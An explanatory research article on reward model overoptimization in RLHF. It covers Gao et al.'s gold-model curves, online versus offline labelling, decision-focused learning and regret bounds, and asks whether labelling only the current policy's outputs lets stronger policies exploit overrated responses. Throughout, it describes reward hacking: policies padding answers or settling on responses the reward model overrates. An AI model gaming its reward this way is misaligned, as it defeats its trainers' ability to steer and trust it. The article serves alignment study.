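# Does training a reward model only where the policy acts reduce reward hacking or invite it from stronger policies?

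## How a learned reward comes to be overoptimized

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. For example, most people can pick the more helpful of two answers, though few could define helpfulness precisely. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score and then trains the system to score highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as one part of a language model's later training, along with training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

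The policy is the system being trained, and it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Researchers want it to maximize the true reward, which is the score that the people giving feedback would assign if they judged every response correctly. Nobody observes that score in full, so training relies on a reward model, a function that learns from a limited number of human judgements to predict the true reward.

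Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the reward model's score while the true reward stalls or falls. Reward hacking is the resulting behaviour, such as long, confident answers that are no more helpful, or strings of rare words that happen to score well. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy does get better at earning the score, but a higher score no longer means it is closer to the goal.

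### From preference pairs to a trained policy

The pipeline starts from a language model that already follows instructions, called the reference policy. It writes two or more responses to a prompt, and a person marks the best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset of such judgements, where the two answers came from different models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking. The person preferred the second answer. The label records only which answer won, so a reward model could learn from this pair to favor accuracy, length or polite hedging.

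The second step fits the reward model r to these choices. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Under the formula, the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives about 95 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula, on average over the labelled pairs.

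The formula uses only differences in score, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of a reward, as Liu and colleagues point out. If a reward model adds ten points to every response to a given prompt, no comparison will expose the error. The error is harmless because the policy also chooses among responses to one prompt. The averaging matters more, because it covers only the labelled pairs. If a kind of response appears in none of those pairs, the reward model still scores it, but the score is an extrapolation.

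In the third step a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy π to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average E is over prompts and the policy's own responses, π₀ is the reference policy, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. The number τ sets the price of moving. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, one of the first applications of the method to large language models, gave several reasons for the penalty. One was to keep the policy from straying too far from the range where the reward model is valid. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026.

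The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues used to check their training runs:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ)

The optimal policy gives each response its probability under the starting policy, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. In one summarization task, Ziegler and colleagues set τ to 0.1 and scaled scores so that one point was one standard deviation among the starting policy's responses. Suppose the reward model overrates one odd kind of response by a single point and scores everything else alike. The multiplier for that kind of response is then e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to the others. If the starting policy produced it once in 100,000 responses, the optimal policy produces it almost one time in five. Ten thousand labelled pairs from the starting policy would most likely contain no instance of it. Real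 runs stop short of the optimum (Ziegler and colleagues measured a clear gap after two million training episodes), but training moves the policy in that direction.

### Why the reward model ends up off its own ground

In a single pass through the pipeline, all the labelled responses date from before the third step. As the policy improves its score, it produces different text, and the reward model must grade outputs unlike those it was fitted on. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe this as the main disadvantage of collecting preferences only once. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the misspecification "decision-dependent", meaning that the optimization itself changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

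Response length is one example. Suppose the longer answer in the labelled pairs is nearly always the better one, because the starting policy tends to be too brief. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" will predict those labels very well. The policy then lengthens its answers, which helps at first. Eventually the answers grow longer than any in the labelled pairs and the extra words are only padding, but the reward model's score doesn't show where the benefit ended.

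Collecting more preference labels on the starting policy's outputs may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the mismatch can persist even with unlimited labels of this kind. Training then converges to the parameters that best predict preferences on the starting policy's outputs. Different parameters will usually be best for the current policy's outputs, so once the policy has changed, the reward model generally predicts preferences on those outputs less well than it could.

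The argument assumes, as Ackermann and colleagues state, that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the human reward exactly. If one did, training on unlimited data would find it, because a language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, and the same parameters would then be best for any distribution of responses. Real reward models cannot represent human judgement perfectly, and they never get unlimited labels. Either limitation is enough to make it matter which responses are labelled.

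### The rise and fall of the gold score

Measuring overoptimization directly would take a great many human judgements, repeated at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward, and called it the gold reward model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses, always preferring the response the gold model scored higher, and held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest and optimized policies against those. Because the gold model could score any output, they could compare the learned score with the "true" one throughout the optimization. Ziegler and colleagues had done something similar on a small scale in 2019, using a sentiment classifier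 in place of human labellers.

The result is the standard picture of the subject. As the policy moves away from its starting point, the learned score keeps climbing, while the gold score climbs with it for a while, peaks and then falls. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with short formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For reinforcement learning the formula is

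R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

and for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the top one, it is

R(d) = d · (α − βd)

Here α represents the early gain, β represents the later damage, and a gold score of zero is the starting policy's level. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held up to n = 60,000.

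They also asked what kind of error causes the decline. Random noise in the learned score would not cause it, because under their assumptions about the noise, a policy selected on a noisy score still improves, though by less than the score indicates. They therefore attribute the decline mainly to the reward model failing outside its training distribution, as in the length example. They inferred this from the shape of the curve and ran no separate experiment to isolate the cause. The explanation is consistent with their finding that the damage term β shrinks smoothly as reward models get larger.

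In these experiments, the KL penalty protected against overoptimization no better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues switched it off for most runs, and when they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Their models belonged to the GPT-3 generation, but the 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across model sizes and later alignment methods, including those that train no separate reward model. Researchers still use the gold-model set-up. Wolf and colleagues, for example, used a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models starting at 70 million parameters.

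A gold model is itself a neural network trained on human preferences, so its mistakes may overlap with those of the smaller reward models, and it lacks the inconsistency of a tired human labeller. Gao and colleagues did not expect their policies to be able to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they advised against extrapolating to systems that can. They compared only two policy sizes and found about the same amount of overoptimization in both. The experiment shows what happens when a single policy is optimized against a frozen reward model, meaning one that gets no further labels. It does not test whether collecting the same number of labels on other outputs would have worked better.

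### Fresh outputs without fresh labels

An obvious remedy, which Gao and colleagues recommend, is to collect new judgements on whatever the policy now does. The literature on this remedy is hard to follow because "online" refers to two different procedures.

In online sampling, the policy writes new responses throughout training and a frozen reward model scores them. In online labelling, people (or something standing in for them) judge the current policy's responses during training, and the reward model is refitted to those judgements. Ordinary RLHF with PPO has online sampling but not online labelling. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, still call it an online method, though they state that its reward model comes from a fixed, offline preference dataset. They contrast it with algorithms such as direct preference optimization, which train on the stored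 pairs and never sample from the policy. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, count training as online if it can query either the source of preferences or an approximation of it, so a frozen reward model qualifies. Others use "online" to mean online labelling. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) defines online algorithms as those that can keep querying the source of preferences itself, and in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) each round of online RLHF adds a newly judged pair of the current policy's responses to the data.

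A finding that "online beats offline" may therefore show only that training on the policy's own outputs helps. It isn't necessarily evidence about where to collect labels. If the policy's outputs no longer resemble the labelled data, sampling more of them only produces more outputs that the frozen reward model has no good basis for scoring.

An older argument for online labelling comes from the study of imitation. A learner trained only on an expert's recorded behaviour can make a mistake, land in a situation the expert never met, and then make more mistakes. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) restate the classic result in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. With an error rate of ε per step, the bound on total mistakes over T steps grows as T²ε, but it grows as Tε if the expert can be asked about the situations the learner actually reaches. For a hundred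 steps and a 1 percent error rate, these terms are 100 and 1. The analogy with RLHF is loose, because much of the theory treats a whole response as a single action, so mistakes can't compound from step to step. The advice to collect judgements on the situations the learner reaches still applies.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues gathered labels continuously from the changing policy and retrained the reward model 19 times after the initial fit. This helped on summarization but made no clear difference on simpler style tasks. The interleaved system was hard to build and debug, and the researchers checked labellers' work too late, so poor judgements sometimes entered training before anyone noticed. They proposed working in batches instead: label, fit the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, then label the new policy's outputs and repeat. This is now called iterated RLHF. *Efficiently Aligning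 Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a current version in which an expert model, rather than a person, grades the latest policy's outputs at fixed intervals, for example every few hundred training steps, and the reward model is fine-tuned on those grades.

Fresh labels cannot correct a fault in the labelling itself, whichever outputs are labelled. The summarizer that Ziegler and colleagues trained with online labels copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71 percent of the time, yet labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96 percent of comparisons. The researchers suspected that some labellers were judging summaries mainly by whether they were copied, because that was quick to check.

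Even accurate labels can cover only a small fraction of the possible responses. Should labelling focus on the responses the current policy produces, or spread across the whole space? Does the answer change for a stronger policy that can find high-scoring behaviour the current one never reached?

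## What "decision-focused" means when the thing learned is the reward

The argument for labelling mainly the current policy's outputs uses an idea from operations research, the field that plans things like delivery routes and stock levels. Planners often have to predict some numbers, such as tomorrow's travel times, and then compute the best plan for those predictions. Researchers call these predict-then-optimize problems. The usual approach trains the predictor to be as accurate as possible and leaves the planning to a separate program. Decision-focused learning instead trains the predictor to make predictions that lead to good plans, so prediction errors matter only if they make the plan worse.

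### Scoring a prediction by its decision

Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey of the field, measure the quality of a decision by its regret. Let c be the true costs, ĉ the predicted costs, f(x, c) the cost of plan x, and x\*(c) the cheapest plan when the costs are c. Then

Regret(ĉ, c) = f(x\*(ĉ), c) − f(x\*(c), c)

The planner chooses a plan using the predicted costs but incurs the true ones. Regret is the true cost of that plan minus the true cost of the plan the planner would have chosen using the true costs.

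Their simplest example has a bag with room for one of two items, say a lamp worth 2.5 and a radio worth 3. Predicting 1.5 for the lamp and 3 for the radio is off by one point, but the planner still packs the radio and loses nothing. Predicting 2.5 for the lamp and 2 for the radio is also off by one point, but the planner packs the lamp and loses 0.5. Predicting 0.5 and 3 has four times the squared error of either, but no regret, because the planner still packs the radio.

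*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) trains predictors on regret and uses an example to show what can happen. A traveller chooses between two routes whose costs depend on a single number, x. There are 20 past cases, and the predictor may use only one straight line per route, although the costs follow curves. Lines fitted by least squares follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the traveller takes the more expensive route over a range of x. Lines fitted for regret lead to no wrong choices in the 20 cases, but they look nothing like the data. Many other pairs of lines do just as well, because they only need to cross between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9.

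A predictor that fit the true costs perfectly would also have zero regret, so there would be no trade-off between accuracy and regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas found that the advantage of training on regret generally grew as the predictor became less able to represent the true costs. This makes the idea attractive for reward models, which also can't represent their target perfectly.

Regret depends on the predicted costs only through the plan they select, so doubling every predicted cost doesn't change it. Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues (2022), in an earlier paper also called *Decision-Focused Learning*, point out that regret is zero as long as the best solution ranks first, whatever the order of the rest. Elmachtoub and Grigas had to rule out a degenerate solution in which the predictor outputs zero for every cost. All plans then tie, and regret is zero if the best of the tied plans counts as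 the choice, so they count the worst one instead.

### Regret needs the true objective

Computing regret requires the true costs, c. Elmachtoub and Grigas have them because their training data record the costs that occurred. Regret is awkward to train on directly, because a small change in the predictions usually leaves the plan unchanged but sometimes switches it abruptly. They replace it with a smoother function, which also requires the true costs. They distinguish their problem from inverse optimization, where the learner sees good decisions and has to infer the objective behind them without any samples of it. Learning a reward from human preferences also has to be done without samples of the true reward.

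Decision-focused methods have spread to reinforcement learning, mostly for learning a model of the environment. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) considers a simple model of how patients respond to treatment. The reward is given, for example a penalty for dangerously low blood pressure, and a detailed simulator provides the patients' true responses. A candidate model can be scored by the reward its treatment plan earns in the simulator. If the model is too simple to predict everything, this training makes it predict blood pressure well at the expense of other variables. It also keeps the model from using capacity on treatments that no good plan would include.

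*DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) estimates the value of each candidate policy from recorded data, without the simulator, then trains a model of the environment to rank the policies in the same order. Across a set of control tasks, this cut regret by more than half while raising squared prediction error by 17 percent. The estimates are imperfect, but they are possible because the reward function is known and can be applied to the records.

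Rewards can be predicted in a decision-focused way. In *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026) predict both the rewards and the dynamics of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting over many steps. They can train on regret because the true rewards and dynamics are recorded for every training instance and missing only for new ones. In *Learning MDPs from Features*, Wang, Perrault and colleagues (2021) likewise learn from recorded trajectories in training problems, then handle new problems that have none.

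RLHF has no such record. Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy's responses, π_r̂ for the policy that results from training on the reward model r̂, and π\* for the comparator policy, the better alternative against which regret is measured. The regret of the reward model is

Regret(r̂) = J(π\*) − J(π_r̂)

Both terms depend on the true reward. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) draw the same contrast with environment models: people can observe how a system moves from state to state, but nobody can observe a reward function outside a few special settings. The paper calls the observability of reward functions a "convenient fiction".

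A real training run has no direct way to minimize regret. People could judge the trained policy's responses, which would give an estimate of J(π_r̂). The other term in the regret is the same for every reward model, so it wouldn't affect which one comes out best. But the estimate would apply to only one reward model. Each adjustment to the reward model leads to a different policy, whose responses people would have to judge afresh, and training makes a great many adjustments. Experiments with a simulated true reward avoid this problem because the judgements take almost no effort, so they can report regret exactly.

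### Three substitutes for regret

Researchers who use decision-focused reward training therefore have to guess which errors would make the policy worse, and they have done this in three main ways.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train simulated robots from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. Earlier methods often chose the clips that seemed most likely to improve the reward model as a whole. Hu and colleagues found that many of those clips showed behaviour the current policy was unlikely to produce. They choose clips from its most recent behaviour instead, on the assumption that errors matter where the policy now acts. They change only which clips are compared and still train the reward model on the ordinary preference loss.

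The paper illustrates wasted labels with a cartoon in which a robot is trying to pick up blocks and the person giving feedback tells it not to harm humans, which doesn't help it grasp them. This is a fair point about efficiency, but this method of choosing questions would leave out labels about harming people for as long as the robot is too clumsy to hurt anyone.

**Reweighting old labels.** Ackermann and colleagues collect no new judgements. They keep the original pairs and change how much each one counts when the reward model is refitted. For a pair of responses y₁ and y₂ to prompt x, the weight is

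w = [π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x)] / [π₀(y₁ | x) · π₀(y₂ | x)]

where π₀ is again the starting policy and π the current one. Suppose one kind of response made up 1 percent of the starting policy's output and makes up 50 percent of the current policy's. Each such response contributes a factor of 50, so a pair containing two of them counts 2,500 times. On average over unlimited data, the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh pairs from the current policy. The old labels remain valid because a person's preference between two given texts doesn't depend on which policy wrote them.

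The method requires that the starting policy could have produced anything the current policy produces. Language models satisfy this automatically because they give every response some probability. But if a kind of response appears in none of the labelled pairs in a finite dataset, reweighting can't make up for the missing labels. Large weights also let a few pairs dominate the fit, and the error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight. A common remedy is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the fit more stable but less faithful to the current policy.

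*WPO* (2024) applies a similar idea to direct preference optimization, which has no separate reward model to refit. It weights each stored pair by the probability of its responses under the current policy, adjusted for their length. Ackermann and colleagues object that this leaves out the denominator of the importance weight, so the correction is right only if the original responses came from a uniform distribution.

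**Asking only what could change the decision.** *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) begins with a robot that has four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't yet know. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so rating those two foods wouldn't help the robot choose between the routes. It only needs to ask about the apple and the corn, instead of all four foods.

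Their algorithm turns this into a general procedure:

1. Keep a probability distribution over reward functions, based on the answers so far.
2. Draw several reward functions from it and train a policy for each. Every resulting policy is roughly optimal under some reward that is still plausible.
3. Find the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
4. Ask the question whose answer should reveal most about that difference, update the distribution, and repeat.

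In a simulated task where a swimming robot had to move down a corridor and stop at a goal, 20 questions chosen this way resulted in a regret of 2.4, compared with 11.8 for randomly chosen questions. The reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. On a suite of standard movement tasks, the method learned faster on average, though random questions did better on a few. It took about 40 hours on the corridor task, while simpler methods took two or three. Lindner and colleagues warn that a method designed to find a good policy in one environment may not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalizes.

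Regan and Boutilier use worst cases where Lindner and colleagues use probabilities. They keep an upper and a lower bound on each reward, which lets them compute the largest regret a policy could have under any reward within those bounds. They choose the policy for which this maximum regret is smallest. To tighten the bounds, they ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular reward is at least b. They pick questions that could reduce the maximum regret and deliberately don't ask about some parts of the reward.

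### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Leaving parts of a reward unasked is safe only if the missing values can't affect the result. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, state the condition precisely. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would generate, and g(R) be whatever the learned reward is for, such as an optimal policy. If R\* is the true reward, the data are sufficient when, for every reward function R′,

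f(R′) = f(R\*) implies g(R′) = g(R\*)

A dataset is sufficient if every reward function that fits it gives the right result, even if many different functions fit. The same comparisons can therefore be sufficient for one purpose and useless for another.

The ambiguity comes from which comparisons people make, not from the use of comparisons itself. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compared every possible stretch of behaviour, with choices following a Bradley-Terry type of formula and no limit on data, only the rewards of impossible events would remain undetermined. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a version for a finite list of responses. If comparisons connect all the responses, directly or through a chain of other responses, and some set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces the choice probabilities, then those scores are unique, apart from a constant added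 to all of them. A response that people have never compared with any other can have any score, so whatever score the reward model gives it is an extrapolation.

It also matters why a behaviour is missing from the data. Skalse and colleagues analyse rewards learned by watching an optimal policy. In states the policy never visits, the learned reward can be almost anything, as long as it doesn't make going there better than what the policy does, because an optimal policy would then have gone. An expert's avoidance of a behaviour is therefore evidence that the behaviour is no better than what the expert does. A half-trained policy may lack a behaviour only because it hasn't found it, and comparisons among the behaviours it does produce give no evidence about whether the missing one is better.

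Sharma and colleagues prove that environment models are also underdetermined, since several different models can achieve the same decision-focused objective. They report that earlier researchers saw this as a possible advantage, because an objective with many solutions is easier to achieve. It is an advantage as long as the model's use stays the same. But suppose a cancer model learned for doctors who prioritize the drug's effect is then used in a palliative ward, where side effects matter more. Models that were equally good before may now give very different advice, so Sharma and colleagues look for one that performs well across a range of rewards.

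In RLHF, a stronger policy can require the reward model to be right about more behaviours, even if the true reward stays the same. Skalse and colleagues caution that even when only one policy is being trained, training often stops short of the optimum, so it may be wise for the reward model to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one.

### A worked example with three responses

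Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is good, B is acceptable, and C looks impressive but would do serious damage. The current policy produces only A and B. One team spreads its labels across all three responses and gets a broad model with no error larger than 0.3. Another team labels only A and B and gets a focused model that scores both exactly but has to extrapolate to score C.

| | A | B | C | Regret if only A and B are available | Regret if C is available too |
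|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.6 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad model | 0.7 | 0.8 | −4.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Focused model | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 6 |

Each policy learns to give the highest-scoring response it can produce. The current policy learns to give B with the broad model, which loses 0.4 compared with the A it learns to give with the focused model. The focused model would therefore do better on any test that uses the current policy's outputs. On an even mix of A and B, its squared error is zero, compared with 0.065 for the broad model.

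A stronger policy can also find C. Trained with the broad model, it still chooses B, for a regret of 0.4. Trained with the focused model, it chooses C, for a regret of 1.0 − (−5) = 6. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, comparisons between A and B are sufficient data for choosing the better of those two responses but not for choosing the best of all three.

The numbers were chosen to make the point, and they work against both models. The focused model does harm only because its estimate for C came out above 1.0. If the estimate had been 0.9, an error of almost six points, the stronger policy would still have chosen A. The broad model underrated A and overrated B, and errors of the same size with the signs reversed would have done no harm. More importantly, the example assumes that the broad model scores C accurately. If C is rare enough, widely spread labels would miss it too, and both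 teams would have to guess its score.

The three substitutes treat C differently. Labelling the current policy's outputs yields no labels for C. Reweighting the old data can be worse. Suppose the starting policy produced C once in a hundred responses, so the old data contain labels showing that C is bad, and the current policy has learned to produce it only once in 100,000. Reweighting then cuts the weight of those labels by a factor of 1,000, so the reward model is refitted with little of the evidence that trained the policy to avoid C.

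Questions chosen to inform the decision may well cover C. If C's reward is very uncertain, some of the reward functions that Lindner and colleagues sample will rank C highest, and a policy that produces C becomes a candidate. This works only if the training procedure can find C when the reward favors it, so the candidates exclude any behavior that current search can't find.

Regan and Boutilier's method shows how little needs to be learned about the reward. Suppose A is known to be worth between 0.9 and 1.1, B between 0.5 and 0.7, and C anywhere between −10 and 10. The worst-case regret of always giving A is 10 − 0.9 = 9.1, because C might be worth 10. If we ask whether C is worth at least zero and the answer is no, the worst-case regret of A falls to zero, even though C could still be worth anything between −10 and 0.

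Ordinary preference labels would do nearly as well. The true gap between B and C is 5.6 points, so under the Bradley-Terry formula people would choose B about 270 times out of 271. The focused model's scores imply that people would choose C about 80 percent of the time. Half a dozen labels would expose the error, but collecting them requires an example of C, which the current policy doesn't produce.

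## Which reward errors cost what

In the three-response example, a stronger policy lost 0.4 with the broad reward model and 6 with the focused one. Any such loss can be split into two kinds of reward error, those on the responses the policy gives and those on the responses it should have given. Labels on the policy's own outputs directly reduce only the first kind.

### The two-term inequality

Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one. J(π) is still the average true reward of a policy's responses, and Ĵ(π) is the average learned reward of the same responses. Let π̂ be the policy trained on r̂ and π\* the comparator. Adding and subtracting the learned rewards of both policies gives

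J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

If π̂ maximizes the learned reward, no policy beats it on that measure, so the middle bracket is zero or negative. Dropping it leaves an upper bound:

Regret ≤ (r − r̂, averaged over π\*'s responses) + (r̂ − r, averaged over π̂'s responses)

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves the same three-part split for decisions made over many steps. Song and colleagues show that the inequality also holds when the objective includes a KL penalty, because the penalty is the same under the true and learned rewards, so it cancels.

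The average over responses from the comparator π\* measures missed opportunity. It is positive when the reward model underrates those responses, so that training doesn't favor them. The average over responses from the trained policy π̂ measures overoptimization, and it is positive when the reward model overrates them. Errors on responses that neither policy gives don't affect either average, so the focused model would have done no harm if it had scored C at 0.9.

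For the stronger policy in the example, which can produce A, B or C, the comparator always gives A. The parts are:

| | Missed opportunity | Middle bracket | Overoptimization | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused model (policy gives C) | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 1.0 − 2.0 = −1 | 2.0 − (−5) = 7 | 6 |
| Broad model (policy gives B) | 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.4 |

All of the focused model's trouble is overoptimization. Once the policy starts producing C, a rating of C would expose the seven-point error.

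Missed opportunity is harder to fix this way. If a fourth response, D, has a true reward of 3 but a learned reward of 0.5 under the focused model, a policy that can produce A, B or D keeps producing A. Its regret against D is 2.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 2. The reward model is exact on everything this policy does, and more ratings of A and B would not reduce the regret.

How serious that is depends on the comparator. Labels on the current policy's outputs cover both terms if the aim is only to choose well among responses it already gives, so decision-focused training leaves no gap. Those labels may cover only one term if the aim is to match a policy that behaves quite differently.

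The overoptimization term also depends on the policy. With the same focused model, it is zero for a policy that can give only A or B.

### Why training finds the overestimates

The two terms behave differently. The choice of comparator doesn't depend on the reward model's errors, so there is no particular reason to expect the model to overrate the comparator's responses rather than underrate them. But training selects π̂ for its high learned scores, and a response can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it.

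Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that must choose one action and knows only the average of some noisy past rewards for each. Suppose 99 actions are worth 0 and have 100 records each, while one other action is worth −1 and has a single record. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the 99 well-tested averages is about 0.25. The bad action looks better than that whenever noise raises its one record by more than 1.25. A learner that picks the highest average would therefore choose the bad action about one time in ten, compared with one time in a hundred for a random pick.

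So a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate is about ten times as likely to choose the bad action as one that picks at random. This happens because the data are uneven. If every action had the same number of records, the learner would choose the bad action less often than random picking would.

The same selection occurs with a reward model. When labels are concentrated on the current policy's outputs, the model's scores are reliable for those outputs and uncertain for others. A policy that can search more widely will tend to settle on an output whose uncertain score happens to be too high. To counter this selection, Jin and colleagues lower each estimate by an amount that reflects its uncertainty, and the remaining regret then depends only on how well the data cover the comparator.

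### Half the data from somewhere else

On-policy labelling also has a timing problem, because each refitted reward model leads to a new policy whose responses nobody has labelled. Ross and Bagnell (2012) solved a closely related problem in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner is given the cost function and has to learn only the dynamics, meaning how a system such as a helicopter responds to its controls. It then plans with what it has learned.

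They first analyse a batch method. The learner samples situations and actions from a fixed exploration distribution ν, fits a model to the outcomes, and plans a policy π̂ using that model. For any comparator π′,

Cost(π̂) ≤ Cost(π′) + planning error + ½ · [c(π̂) + c(π′)] · H · ε

Here ε is the model's average prediction error on the exploration data, and H converts single-step errors into total cost. The mismatch coefficient c(π) is the largest ratio, over all pairs of situation and action, of a pair's frequency under policy π to its frequency in the exploration data. If steep banks make up 1 percent of the exploration data and 30 percent of π̂'s flying time, c(π̂) is at least 30.

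Ross and Bagnell consider the comparator's coefficient, c(π′), inevitable, since no method can be expected to match a policy that spends its time where there are hardly any data. They object to c(π̂) because nobody knows π̂ before fitting the model, so the guarantee has to cover the worst policy that might result. They think something close to this worst case is likely in practice, because a model that underestimates the cost of a rarely explored region leads the planner there. Exploring everything evenly keeps c(π̂) finite, but it then grows with the number of situations and actions. Language models can't be explored this way, because a single prompt has more possible responses than anyone could list.

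Their alternative works in rounds:

1. Plan a policy with the current model.
2. Collect new data, half by running that policy and half from ν.
3. Add the new data to everything collected so far and refit the model.
4. Repeat.

The guarantee becomes

Cost(best policy in the sequence) ≤ Cost(π′) + average planning error + c(π′) · H · (ε_class + ε_learn)

where ε_class is the error of the best single model in the class on all the data, and ε_learn shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, provided the fitting method is a suitable one. The coefficient c(π̂) has disappeared. The comparator's coefficient is still there.

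The reason is easiest to see for a reward on single responses. Let err(·) be the average size of the reward model's error on some set of responses, π_n the policy trained on that reward model in round n, and c the comparator's mismatch coefficient, which is never below 1. Then

Regret(π_n) ≤ err(π\*) + err(π_n) ≤ c · err(ν) + err(π_n) ≤ 2c · err(mix)

where "mix" is the half-and-half data from that round. A policy with high regret therefore produces, in its own round, data on which its reward model is visibly wrong, and those data go into the next fit. This can't continue indefinitely unless no reward model in the class fits the accumulated data. Ross and Bagnell put their guarantee as an alternative of this kind: either the method finds good policies, or the class contains no model with low error on the data, in which case researchers need a better class. The batch method offers no such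 signal, because its model can fit the training data well and still lead to a bad policy.

The exploration half of the data matters as much as the on-policy half, because without it nothing limits err(π\*). Ross and Bagnell also warn against letting exploration shrink to a small share of the data, because the model could then fit the policy's own behaviour well but the exploration data poorly.

They tested this on a simulated helicopter, comparing their half-and-half method with the batch method and with an earlier procedure by Abbeel and Ng. The earlier procedure uses an expert's flights in the first round and then only flights by the learned policies. It improved on the initial policy and then stopped improving. The half-and-half method performed well with all three exploration distributions they tried, while the batch method did so with only one of the three in each of the two hovering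 tasks. This is evidence that on-policy data help but are not enough by themselves. However, the experiment used models of dynamics, not reward models, and did not test the finished model with a stronger planner.

### What changes when the unknown is the reward

In theory, the argument also applies to rewards, but the data are much harder to collect. In the simpler hovering task, the helicopter method used 50 rounds of 100 samples, and the simulator supplied each outcome. For a reward model, each of those 5,000 samples would need a judgement. Half of the judgements would be of responses the current policy doesn't give, so they would seem wasted to a team focused on its next evaluation.

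Those responses also need a source. Ross and Bagnell note that the ideal exploration distribution is the behaviour of a near-optimal policy, and for the helicopter they could use an expert controller. In RLHF the nearest equivalents are answers written by skilled people or by a stronger model. These answers don't help with a kind of response that neither has produced.

Comparisons bring a further complication. Song and colleagues write the inequality in terms of differences:

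Regret ≤ average of [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] − [r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂)]

with y₁ drawn from the comparator and y₂ from the trained policy, for the same prompt. It is reassuring that only differences appear, since comparisons reveal nothing else. But each difference is between one policy's response and the other's, so the relevant comparisons are those that link the two.

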